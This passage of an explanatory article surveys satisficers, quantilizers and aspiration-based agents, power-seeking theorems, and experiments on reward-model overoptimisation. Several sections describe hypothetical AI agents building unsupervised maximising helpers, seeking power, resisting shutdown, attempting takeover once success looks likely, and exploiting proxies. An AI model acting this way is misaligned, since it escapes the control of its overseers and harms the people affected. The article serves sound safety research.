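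The agent would eventually stop checking if each check lost it something it values. It would stop after nine checks at a loss of 0.001 paperclips per check, and after nineteen at a loss of a millionth of a paperclip. Only losses by the agent's own measure count. A check that used the entire output of a power station could be very expensive for other people without any loss to the agent.

Extreme plans do not always make an agent more certain of reaching its goal, though. One commenter thought that a satisficer might prefer modest requests to taking over the world, since a takeover would provoke opposition and could end in defeat. The same reasoning applies to an agent that maximises a capped utility, and it implies that whether the agent behaves mildly depends on how capable it is. Suppose a modest plan reaches the cap with a probability of 0.99. A takeover would raise this to 0.9999 if it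 succeeded but leave the agent with nothing if it failed. The takeover is then the better plan only if its chance of success is above about 99.01%. An agent with a 98% chance of a successful takeover would behave mildly in every test, while a successor with the same utility function and a 99.5% chance would attempt the takeover.

### Building a helper that maximises

A satisficer can also meet its standard by building a maximiser. One commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considered this the real problem, arguing that a simple and effective way to satisfice is often to create a helper that gathers as many resources as it can. The helper may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has met its standard.

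The agent in the earlier example, which has to make a slow program run in under ten seconds, could write a script that generates variants of the program, keeps the fastest and rents more servers whenever they would speed up the search. After an hour the script finds a version that takes nine seconds. The agent hands in this version and stops, but the script keeps renting servers and looking for a faster one, because the agent's standard doesn't cover what the script does.

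This argument needs weaker assumptions than the one about self-modification, because the agent doesn't need access to its own code or a risk of missing its target. It only has to think of building a helper before it finds another acceptable plan, which could happen more often as agents get better at writing software. If its standard concerns only the result, it has no reason to switch the helper off afterwards, and it may have a slight reason to leave it running in case the work it handed in turns out to be faulty.

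The helper could be dangerous without being a maximiser. Another commenter gave the example of a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself without ever comparing options.

Designers could add a rule against creating such things, but Armstrong agreed in the comments that such a rule would be very hard to write. A ban on copying the agent would not cover a script, and a ban on programs that maximise would require a reliable way to recognise them, which evaluators lack even for the agent itself. Evaluators can, however, check what is still running after the agent has reported back. Without that check, the agent in the example would correctly pass as a satisficer while its script kept using up servers.

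### What the standard leaves open

In 2015 Armstrong moved the emphasis away from self-modification. His post, which the LessWrong page *Satisficer* lists as *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, argues that people picture a satisficer as an agent that does the minimum needed to reach its goal, but never specify what the minimum is. Armstrong's example is an agent that can meet its standard by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else, but it could also first turn itself into a maximiser or send out a machine to convert the universe into cream cheese. All of these plans meet its standard, so designers who want the agent to prefer the plan with the smallest effects have to build in that preference.

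A satisficer's mildness in a test may come from how it chooses among acceptable plans, such as by the order in which it thinks of them. Greater capability can change the outcome even if the agent's standard for an acceptable plan and its way of choosing stay the same. An agent that picks at random among ten acceptable plans, all modest, will always look mild. If a more capable version can think of 1,000 acceptable plans and 900 are extreme, picking at random will produce an extreme plan 90% of the time.

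A satisficer with several standards has fewer acceptable plans. A commenter on the 2011 post suggested that this might protect people, because an agent that pursued one thing to the extreme would usually fall short on another. Armstrong replied that two standards, N₁ for U₁ and N₂ for U₂, reduce to one, because the agent can satisfice the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ with a threshold of zero. This combined standard is stricter than the two separate ones, because the expected value of the smaller difference can be negative even when both differences are positive on average. The commenter answered that an agent with more things to take into account would find it harder to neglect the rest of what people value. Designers would still have to list enough of those things.

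*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) describes an agent that aims to keep its expected utility between two limits, q and r. The agent will not in general turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser might end up above r. In the post's example, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and chooses which to receive as its utility. Its expected utility is 1/2 if it chooses at random and 2/3 if it always takes the larger number. If it wants an expected utility very close to 1/2, it can choose at random, but it can't always take the larger number. If it wants one very close to 2/3, it has to take the larger number nearly every time. The limits can therefore prevent an agent from maximising or force it to maximise, depending on where they are set.

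The post also describes an agent that takes the larger number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise chooses at random. Armstrong says no natural utility function would make a maximiser behave this way. The post gives the agent's expected utility as 19/48, but it should be 25/48, because the larger of two random numbers between 1/2 and 1 averages 5/6. This correction changes the interval the agent would need but doesn't affect the point of the example.

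Aiming for an interval of expected utility does not guarantee mild behaviour either. Suppose an extreme plan has an expected utility of 1 and doing nothing has an expected utility of 0. An agent that wants an expected utility between 0.4 and 0.6 can toss a coin and carry out the extreme plan if it lands heads. This gives an expected utility of 0.5, but the agent still carries out the full plan half the time. *Agents that don't become maximisers* identifies this weakness, and Armstrong concedes in the comments that the design is not really any better than a satisficer.

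An agent whose goal has both an upper and a lower limit may also avoid information. If it wants its estimate of the probability that a claim is true to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video would show whether the claim is true, its best move may be not to watch the video. The later designs in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* start from a similar goal, which is to make an expected value equal a given target.

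### Why satisficers tend to keep their options open

A satisficer might also seek power without rewriting itself or building anything. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that, under certain assumptions, satisficers favour larger sets of possible outcomes for most of the goals they could have. Power here means being able to reach a wide range of outcomes, so an agent that stays alive has more power than one that dies.

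Alexander Turner and other colleagues had proved a similar result for maximisers in 2021. Turner and Tadepalli found that the result depends on a property called retargetability, which many kinds of agent share. A way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever an agent's goal leads it to the first set, rearranging the goal would lead the agent to the second.

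Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If the player's character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random among the outcomes that reach it. The six possible orders give these results:

| Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Utility of ghost | Good enough | Chance of survival |
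|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Cherry, apple | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry, apple | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Cherry, ghost | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple, ghost | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry, ghost | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple, ghost | 1/2 |

Survival is more likely than death in two of the six cases and equally likely in the other four. The general theorem covers any larger set of outcomes that contains n copies of a smaller one, as the two fruits contain two copies of the ghost. For every goal, at least n times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

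The satisficer's chance of survival, averaged over the six cases, is 2/3. The average is the same for a maximiser, which survives in four of the six cases, and for an agent that always picks the worst outcome. An agent that picks at random has a 2/3 chance in every case. Changing the satisficer's threshold doesn't change its average. At a threshold of 0 it accepts every outcome and has a 2/3 chance of survival in every case, and at a threshold of 7 it makes the same choices as a maximiser. If there were 99 ways to survive and one way to die, all these agents would survive 99% of the time on average.

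The tendency to keep options open is therefore different from maximising, because it comes from the number of outcomes that lie in each direction. A satisficer that avoids the ghost may eat one cherry and stop. But lowering an agent's standard does not remove the tendency, so a modest goal alone may not keep an agent from resisting shutdown. The threshold can still matter a great deal for a particular goal. If the ghost has a utility of 10 and the apple 5, a maximiser dies every time, while a satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts either and survives half the time.

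The result requires the satisficer to choose at random among all acceptable outcomes, which Simon's satisficer does not do. If it always considers the ghost first and accepts any value of at least 3, it dies in four of the six cases, which reverses the tendency. An AI agent that first considers shutting down or asking for permission might likewise accept that option for most of its possible goals.

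The agent must also know how to reach the outcomes it picks. Turner and Tadepalli note that driving to a randomly chosen destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. They use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, to show how capability matters. An early learning method called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no reward for objects elsewhere can make it leave. A method that explores further may stay in the first room for a key if keys earn more than swords, and leave to fetch a sword if swords earn more.

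Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning methods will be more retargetable in this way, and so will produce agents with a stronger tendency to seek power. If they are right, a satisficer that does not try to keep its options open could start to do so when it becomes more capable, even if its standard and the stakes stay the same. They also list exceptions. For example, the results would not apply if the agent's way of making decisions were not retargetable, and would be no cause for concern if its goals were in line with human interests.

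### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such theorems support predictions of catastrophe. The paper discusses the 2021 result about maximisers, but its main objections also apply to satisficers, because Turner and Tadepalli count rearranged goals in the same way.

One objection is that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it, let alone pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for many goals, but most people do not rob banks, even when they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. A theorem about keeping options open doesn't establish that an agent would disempower humanity, since even an agent that wants to save the whales benefits from having more options. Thorstad also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering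 people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

The gap is wider for a satisficer, because it needs only enough options to meet its standard. But the possible harm depends on what that standard requires, and a single high standard could require a great deal.

Thorstad also questions how the theorems count outcomes. In Thorstad's example, designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that, for most goals, an agent would tend to go there. That would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. But if the prediction is wrong because any sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents do.

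The same problem arises in Pac-Man. Suppose the character's death can leave any of four patterns on the screen, and each pattern counts as a separate outcome with its own utility. There are now four ways to die and two ways to survive. The average chance of survival falls from 2/3 to 1/3, although nothing a player would care about has changed.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can infer little about what an agent will do from the values it might have had. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but this does not mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making Thorstad any more likely to become a criminal. Training could likewise make some goals much more likely than others.

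This is a serious objection to using the theorem to predict what trained agents will do. The count would be a fair guide if training were about equally likely to produce each rearrangement of a goal, but Turner and Tadepalli do not show that it is. They also note that a trained agent may not pursue its reward at all. Their argument is stronger when designers know little about which goal training will produce, because designers then have less reason to expect one of the few goals that favour shutdown.

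Thorstad expects advanced systems to learn human values well enough to avoid the worst goals, partly because language models already show a good understanding of morality. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise an unacceptable plan when someone describes it, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do halfway through a task, when its acceptable plans had failed and it had to find the next one itself.

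## Designs meant to stay mild

A satisficer rejects plans that fall below its standard but may take any plan that meets it. Armstrong argued that this could include turning itself into a maximiser. Designers who want mild behaviour therefore have to restrict how the agent chooses among acceptable plans. Researchers have proved guarantees for two designs that do this, the quantilizer and the aspiration-based agent. Both guarantees hold however capable the agent becomes, but they depend on assumptions that are harder to meet when people want more from the agent.

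### Quantilizers and their bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in AI safety. The agent starts from a baseline, which is a distribution of actions that its designers trust. The baseline could be the actions people would take in the same situation, weighted by how likely they are. The agent then chooses in three steps:

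1. It ranks the actions in the baseline by expected utility.
2. It keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the baseline's total probability.
3. It picks one of these at random, with the same relative weights as in the baseline.

An agent can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by drawing 1,000 actions from the baseline and picking at random among the best ten. With q = 1, a quantilizer only imitates the baseline, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the baseline's actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer with a human baseline as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

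Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the baseline and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the agent keeps have a total probability of q in the baseline. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the agent divides each by q, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any harm that the agent's utility function leaves out, with c(a) never below zero. The expected harm is then

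E_P[c] = Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)c(a)/q = E_γ[c]/q

A quantilizer causes at most 1/q times the expected harm of the baseline, even if its designers don't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Suppose the baseline for the slow program consists of a million equally likely solutions by human programmers. One solution takes over other people's servers and produces the fastest program. This is the worst case for a quantilizer that ranks solutions by speed, because the dangerous solution stays in the pool it samples from, however small that pool gets.

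| q | Solutions in the pool | Chance of the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | Certain |

At q = 0.000001 the bound only says that the probability is at most 1, which is true of any event.

No rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the baseline, a harm caused only by that action would break the bound. A rule that keeps the bound for every possible harm must therefore keep every action within that limit. Expected utility is then highest when the top-ranked actions get as much probability as the limit allows, which is how a quantilizer distributes it.

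A maximiser can have a guarantee too, but it needs a stronger assumption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a proxy that differs from the true value by at most ε for every available policy. The policy with the highest proxy score may be overrated by ε and the best policy underrated by ε, so a maximiser loses at most 2ε of true value. If designers knew of such a limit, they would have little need for a quantilizer. Usually they can check only typical actions, and an error that is small for those may be very large for the unusual actions a maximiser finds. The quantilizer's bound requires only that the average error under the baseline be small.

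### What higher stakes and capability do to the bound

Unlike a maximiser that uses resources to search, a quantilizer behaves the same way when the stakes rise uniformly. If every outcome becomes worth 100 times as much to it, its actions keep the same ranking and probabilities. But the bound on expected harm rises with the severity of the harm. If a catastrophe with a probability of at most one in 10,000 becomes 1,000 times worse, the bound also becomes 1,000 times higher.

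The bound does not depend on the agent's capability either. A more capable agent predicts the results of its actions better and may rank them differently, but no ranking can raise an action's probability above γ(a)/q. The actual risk can still rise with capability, up to that bound. A weak agent may not realise that taking over servers would speed up the program, so it ranks that solution low and never chooses it. With q = 0.01, a more capable agent that ranks it first chooses it once in 10,000 runs. Tests of the weaker agent would not reveal this risk.

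The more serious difficulty arises when designers want better results. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a human baseline performs, by its own measure, as well as a typical attempt from the best 1% of human attempts. To get a result that people achieve once in a billion attempts, its designers would have to set q to about one in a billion. The bound would then be useless against any harm that the baseline causes more often than that. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes q as a knob that designers can turn for what seems to be better performance, adding risk as they do, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

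Companies apply similar pressure when they draw many answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score. If they draw 100, any particular answer is at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw, because it has to be among the 100. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of a single answer. The baseline here is the model's ordinary answers, so the limit is more reassuring the less harmful those answers are.

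*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted baseline would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. That error is hard to estimate when harms are rare. To be 95% confident that the baseline causes a catastrophe less than once in a million actions, an evaluator would need to see no catastrophes in about three million independent samples.

The choice of baseline also affects whether a quantilizer tends to keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking results cover quantilizers with a baseline in which every outcome is equally likely. A human baseline can limit that tendency. If people in the agent's position would resist being replaced in 1 in 1,000 cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 resists in at most 1 in 100.

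### Hidden benefits and three games

The proof assumes that the utility function leaves out only harms. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined the case where it also leaves out benefits. In this setting, true performance is the proxy score plus a hidden part, and human demonstrations are the baseline.

Suppose the hidden part is worth +5 in the 90% of demonstrations with the lowest proxy scores and −55 in the top 10%. The average is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 55 = −1, so the demonstrations look nearly harmless. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 imitates only the top 10% and loses 55. If the hidden part could never be positive, an average of −1 would limit the quantilizer's average loss to 10.

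Carey proved that a quantilizer offers the best guarantee if the hidden benefits have a known limit. If the hidden benefits have no limit but the hidden harms do, either pure imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee. MIRI similarly warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Decisions by a government in a crisis may be like this, since even routine choices could save or end many lives. The guarantee may therefore be weakest for the decisions that matter most to other people.

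Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive to a finish line but is scored on how far right it is. In Hopper, it should make a one-legged robot hop forwards but is scored on leaning forwards. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the usual game score, which the agent can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, though the designer does not want this. Carey trained quantilizers on the best-scoring human games, with q between 0.5 and 0.01, and compared them with agents that imitated all the human games and agents that optimised the proxy.

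The quantilizers had better true performance than the optimisers in all three games, because the optimisers exploited the proxies. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than plain imitation in Hopper, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Video Pinball was the only game with a theoretical guarantee. Lack of data was probably a difficulty there, since the top 1% of its 380 human games is only about four games. Carey notes that a trained quantilizer sees only samples from the baseline and copies the chosen games imperfectly, so the theoretical bound may not apply to it exactly.

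These games are a long way from a general AI agent. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Many decisions and successors

The bound applies to one decision, and an agent makes many. If it quantilizes each of two independent decisions with q = 0.1, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as in the baseline. After ten decisions, the factor can reach 10^10. This matters when harm comes from a combination of actions. An agent that writes a program line by line could choose only lines that human programmers often write and still produce a program that almost no human programmer would write.

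If each decision causes its harm separately, the total harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's total, but that limit grows with the length of the run. At a risk of one in 10,000 per decision, the upper limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 1 after 10,000 decisions.

The designers could instead have the agent quantilize once, over complete plans. The factor of 1/q then applies to the whole run, but the agent has far less freedom at each step. Spreading q = 0.01 evenly over 100 independent decisions gives a q of about 0.955 for each, so the agent can discard only the worst 4.5% of its options at each one. Someone also has to choose the value of q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when an agent could adapt its own threshold as it learns.

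A quantilizer might also build or become something that does not quantilize. *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its decision rule when it improves itself or creates new agents. A successor that maximises the same utility function would score higher on that function, so building one would rank high among the quantilizer's options.

MIRI's partial answer is that maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize, because handing over to a maximiser may be very rare in the baseline. If people in the baseline would do this in 1 of 10,000 cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it in at most 1 of 100. But programmers often write scripts that search for the fastest version of a program, and sometimes leave them running, so building such a script would not be rare if their habits were the baseline. The protection also weakens as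 people delegate more work to AI systems, because an up-to-date human baseline will include more delegation.

An agent that plans to improve itself has to trust a future version whose actions it can't predict in detail. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results that researchers had by 2019 on this kind of trust covered only limited decision rules, such as satisficing with a threshold. This gives satisficers an unexpected advantage, but the results show only that a satisficer can trust its successor to reach the threshold, not that the successor will be mild.

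### Agents that aim for a range

A quantilizer always prefers more utility, within the limits of its baseline. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) instead describes an agent that aims for an expected total within a given range, called its aspiration. The agent needs a complete model of its task, including the probability of every result of every action. The task must have a finite number of situations and no way to return to an earlier one. The agent first works backwards from the end of the task to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach from each situation and after each action.

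Suppose its aspiration is 9 to 11 paperclips. It can use a small machine, with which its expected total can be anything from 4 to 8, or a large one, with a range of 12 to 40. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It picks an action freely, for example the small machine.
2. It shifts its aspiration just far enough to fit what that action can achieve, which gives 6 to 8. If the aspiration were too wide to fit, the agent would also shrink it.
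3. Because 6 to 8 is too low, it picks a second action that errs in the other direction. For the large machine, the shifted aspiration is 12 to 14.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back into the original range. With a half chance of each, the average is 9 to 11.

Suppose the agent ends up with the small machine, which has an even chance of jamming before it makes anything. The agent can reach an expected total of 6 to 10 if the machine works and 2 to 6 if it jams, or 4 to 8 on average. Its current aspiration is centred on 7, three-quarters of the way up that average range. The agent centres its next aspiration three-quarters of the way up the new range, at 9 if the machine works and 5 if it jams. It therefore aims for 8 to 10 or for 4 to 6, which average to its current aspiration of 6 to 8. The agent repeats the procedure from each new situation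 until the task ends.

When the machine jams, the agent lowers its aspiration to 4 to 6 paperclips and does not try to catch up, because it allowed for a possible jam when it set its aims. A satisficer that kept its standard of nine would search harder. This design could stay mild under some kinds of situational pressure, as long as its model included the setback.

It also differs from a satisficer in having an upper limit. Dima and colleagues show that even an aspiration that starts with only a lower limit can change during the task. The agent may shrink its aspiration as it goes, so a later aspiration can have an upper limit below the highest total the agent could still reach. The agent can then no longer maximise.

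The design guarantees that the expected total will lie in the original range if the agent could reach that range at the start and its model is correct. A single run can still end far outside the range. If greater capability brings new actions, the guarantee still holds, but the agent may use them. Suppose it discovers an extreme plan that yields at least 1,000 paperclips. It could choose this plan with a probability of about 0.3% to balance the small machine, and its expected total would still be between 9 and 11.

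Designers can narrow the choice by giving the agent several aspirations at once. For example, it might have to deliver a parcel with a probability of at least 0.95 while keeping the probability of damaging something to at most 0.01. The agent then shifts and mixes multidimensional regions much as it does ranges. This limits the chance of damage, but only of the kinds that the designers have listed and the model can predict. Like a satisficer's standard, the aspirations don't cover what a helper does after the task ends.

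Dima and colleagues suggest using the agent's freedom to choose between actions to apply additional safety criteria. For example, an agent could favour actions close to a human default, or avoid situations that would let it make its surroundings very unpredictable. They advise against fully minimising any of these measures, because that would bring back the problems of optimisation. The criteria only make some actions less likely, and the proof about the expected total does not cover safety.

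### Does mildness cost too much?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts the reasoning behind satisficers and quantilizers, which is that finding a way to hack a reward may take more optimisation than doing the task as intended. But it expects these designs to lose a lot of performance because they restrict the agent's planning and actions in every situation. For example, a quantilizer that writes software would settle for a good design even when the best one was safe. The paper concludes that these designs are unlikely to improve safety enough to justify the lost performance.

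DeepMind offers no measurement to support this judgement about cost. The document notes that researchers have not tried most methods of limiting optimisation in frontier systems. The exception it gives is a method that trains an agent only on short-term results and on an overseer's approval of its plans.

The size of the loss also depends on how well the proxy measures what the designer wants. In Carey's three games, full optimisation did better than limited optimisation on the proxy but worse on what the designer wanted. Where the proxy is good, however, limiting the agent will mostly lose useful work. MIRI mentions that restricting the quantilizer's impact only in a chosen domain, and allowing larger effects elsewhere, could reduce the loss.

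In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, agents pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes in a complex environment tend to cause catastrophes once they are capable enough, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agents' capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. If those conditions hold for real systems, an unrestricted agent is the wrong standard for judging how much performance a mild one gives up. A company would still have to find the right limit, and competitors might gain from exceeding it until something went wrong.

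### Satisfying preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Developers train today's AI systems rather than writing their decision rules, so a system may acquire preferences that nobody intended. A 2026 proposal suggests that developers satisfy such preferences when this takes few resources. For example, an AI that wants high scores might be content with a high score from a grader, even if the developers never used that score to change the public model. Developers would give the AI what it wants at the end of each task unless they had caught it undermining their control, and would give it slightly more for good work.

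The developers would find out how much is enough for the AI by offering it choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something better. If a modest payment satisfies an AI's preference, the AI will refuse even a small risk of losing that payment.

Let u be the value of the payment to the AI, as a fraction of the best outcome it could get by taking control. Let d be its confidence that the developers will keep paying, and p its chance of taking control successfully. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, a maximiser cooperates as long as

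p < d × u

If the payment is worth 0.99 and the AI is 95% confident of receiving it, it cooperates until its chance of success reaches about 94%. If the payment is worth only 0.3, it stops cooperating when that chance reaches 28.5%.

Whether the AI stays satisfied as its options grow depends first on how much it values getting more. If a full score is worth 1 to it and nothing is worth more, new options do not reduce u. But if it values servers in proportion to their number, receiving ten servers is worth 0.01 when it could seize 1,000 and only 0.00001 when it could seize a million.

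Capability also raises p. Even a maximiser with a capped utility would eventually prefer to take control, once it thought a takeover was more likely to succeed than the developers were to keep their promise. An AI that truly aimed only to meet a fixed standard would not need to take control, although its standard alone would not forbid it. According to the proposal, satisfying an AI's preferences would not be enough to make a vastly superhuman system safe, and the method is mainly a way to get honest work from earlier systems.

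One objection is that the AI may have other, more ambitious preferences. If 90% of its motivation is to get high scores and 10% is to gain long-term power, satisfying the desire for scores could leave it driven mainly by the desire for power. This would probably make matters worse, as acknowledged in the proposal. Developers would therefore need good evidence that nearly all of the AI's unintended preferences took little to satisfy, which is much harder to get than such evidence about one of them.

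A satisfied AI might also work less hard. If it keeps going after its program has failed the tests ten times because it wants a high score, an assured payment could make it give up earlier. Further training could restore its effort, but might also make it care less about the payment. But an AI that no longer worried about its score might do less reward hacking, which would be especially useful in work that people can't easily check.

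The AI also has to believe the offer and reveal what it wants. In two informal trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of getting whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. It denied having such preferences in both trials, and in one it declined to choose. The denials may have been accurate, or the model may have learned that developers disapprove of such preferences. Repeated choices with real payments would be better evidence. Even then, the AI's response to a gamble set up by developers may not show how it would act on its own estimate of its chances of taking control, which could be too high.

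## Experiments that optimise a proxy harder

Optimisation pressure is easier to raise in an experiment than stakes or capability. A researcher can sample more answers from a language model and pick the highest-scoring one, or train the model against the score for longer. If the researcher also separately measures what the score is a proxy for, they can check whether the two keep rising together. Often both rise at first, but then the score keeps rising while the other measure levels off or falls, so a test with little optimisation can miss flaws in the proxy.

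### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* describes four forms of the law, following a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height will get better players than one who picks at random, but they will play less well than you would expect from their height. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score two points above the mean will then have a true quality only one point above the mean, on average. Harder selection widens this gap, but average true quality still rises with the score.

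In causal Goodhart, raising the proxy does not raise the goal, because the two are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. Similarly, if informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length may produce longer answers that contain no more information.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it correlated with the goal. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page and worse beyond that, and an evaluator who sees only short answers will not notice the decline. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the proxy on purpose.

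According to *Embedded Agency*, these forms tend to appear in a set order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Weak optimisation stays among typical options, where extremal failures don't show. A search is unlikely to produce an agent that intends to manipulate the proxy unless the search is powerful, and such an agent has reason to wait until testing is over. The order is a rough generalisation, not an experimental result, and a proxy that misjudges ordinary answers can fail much earlier. But if the order is broadly right, tests that apply little optimisation will mostly reveal regressional failures, which do the least damage.

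### A reward model in place of human judges

A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and companies use its scores to train language models. Measuring how badly these scores can mislead would take a very large number of human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges.

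This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Gao and colleagues used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the answers of GPT-3 models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The experiments used two methods to optimise the proxy score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward, and training changes the language model itself.

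To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues calculated how far the distribution of answers had moved from that of the original model. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they come apart. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true score:

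- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The original model's average score counts as 0. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how steeply the true score rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends down. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

| Answers drawn (n) | Distance d | True score |
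|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A test at n = 4 shows only improvement. Beyond n = 148, the true score declines gradually, and the answer picked from 10,000 is still better than the one picked from four. By this formula, the true score would not fall back to that of an unselected answer until n reached about 24 million.

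The result at n = 4 is not enough to predict the decline. If α were 0.8 and β were 0, the true score at n = 4 would also be 0.64, but at n = 10,000 it would be 2.29. Measurements over a wider range are more informative. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement. The same KL divergence can therefore mean different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. They look more alike when compared by proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same true score, but its true score peaked higher.

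The simple random noise described above cannot explain the decline, because with noise alone, true quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because harder optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

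### The size of the proxy and of the model

As the proxy's parameter count grew, β fell smoothly and the true score reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The size of the language model had less effect. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. But its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was nearly the same. In this experiment, a more capable model did not exploit the proxy more. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Pan and colleagues (2022) found sudden transitions in some other environments.

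These experiments change how answers are selected or the model that writes them, but not how much a better outcome is worth to a finished model. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so a satisficer's output could show the same decline even if the satisficer never looked for a better option. Reinforcement learning does change the model, and the decline there shows that training can shift a model's behaviour toward the proxy. It doesn't show how the model would behave if the stakes rose after training ended.

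### Newer models and proxies

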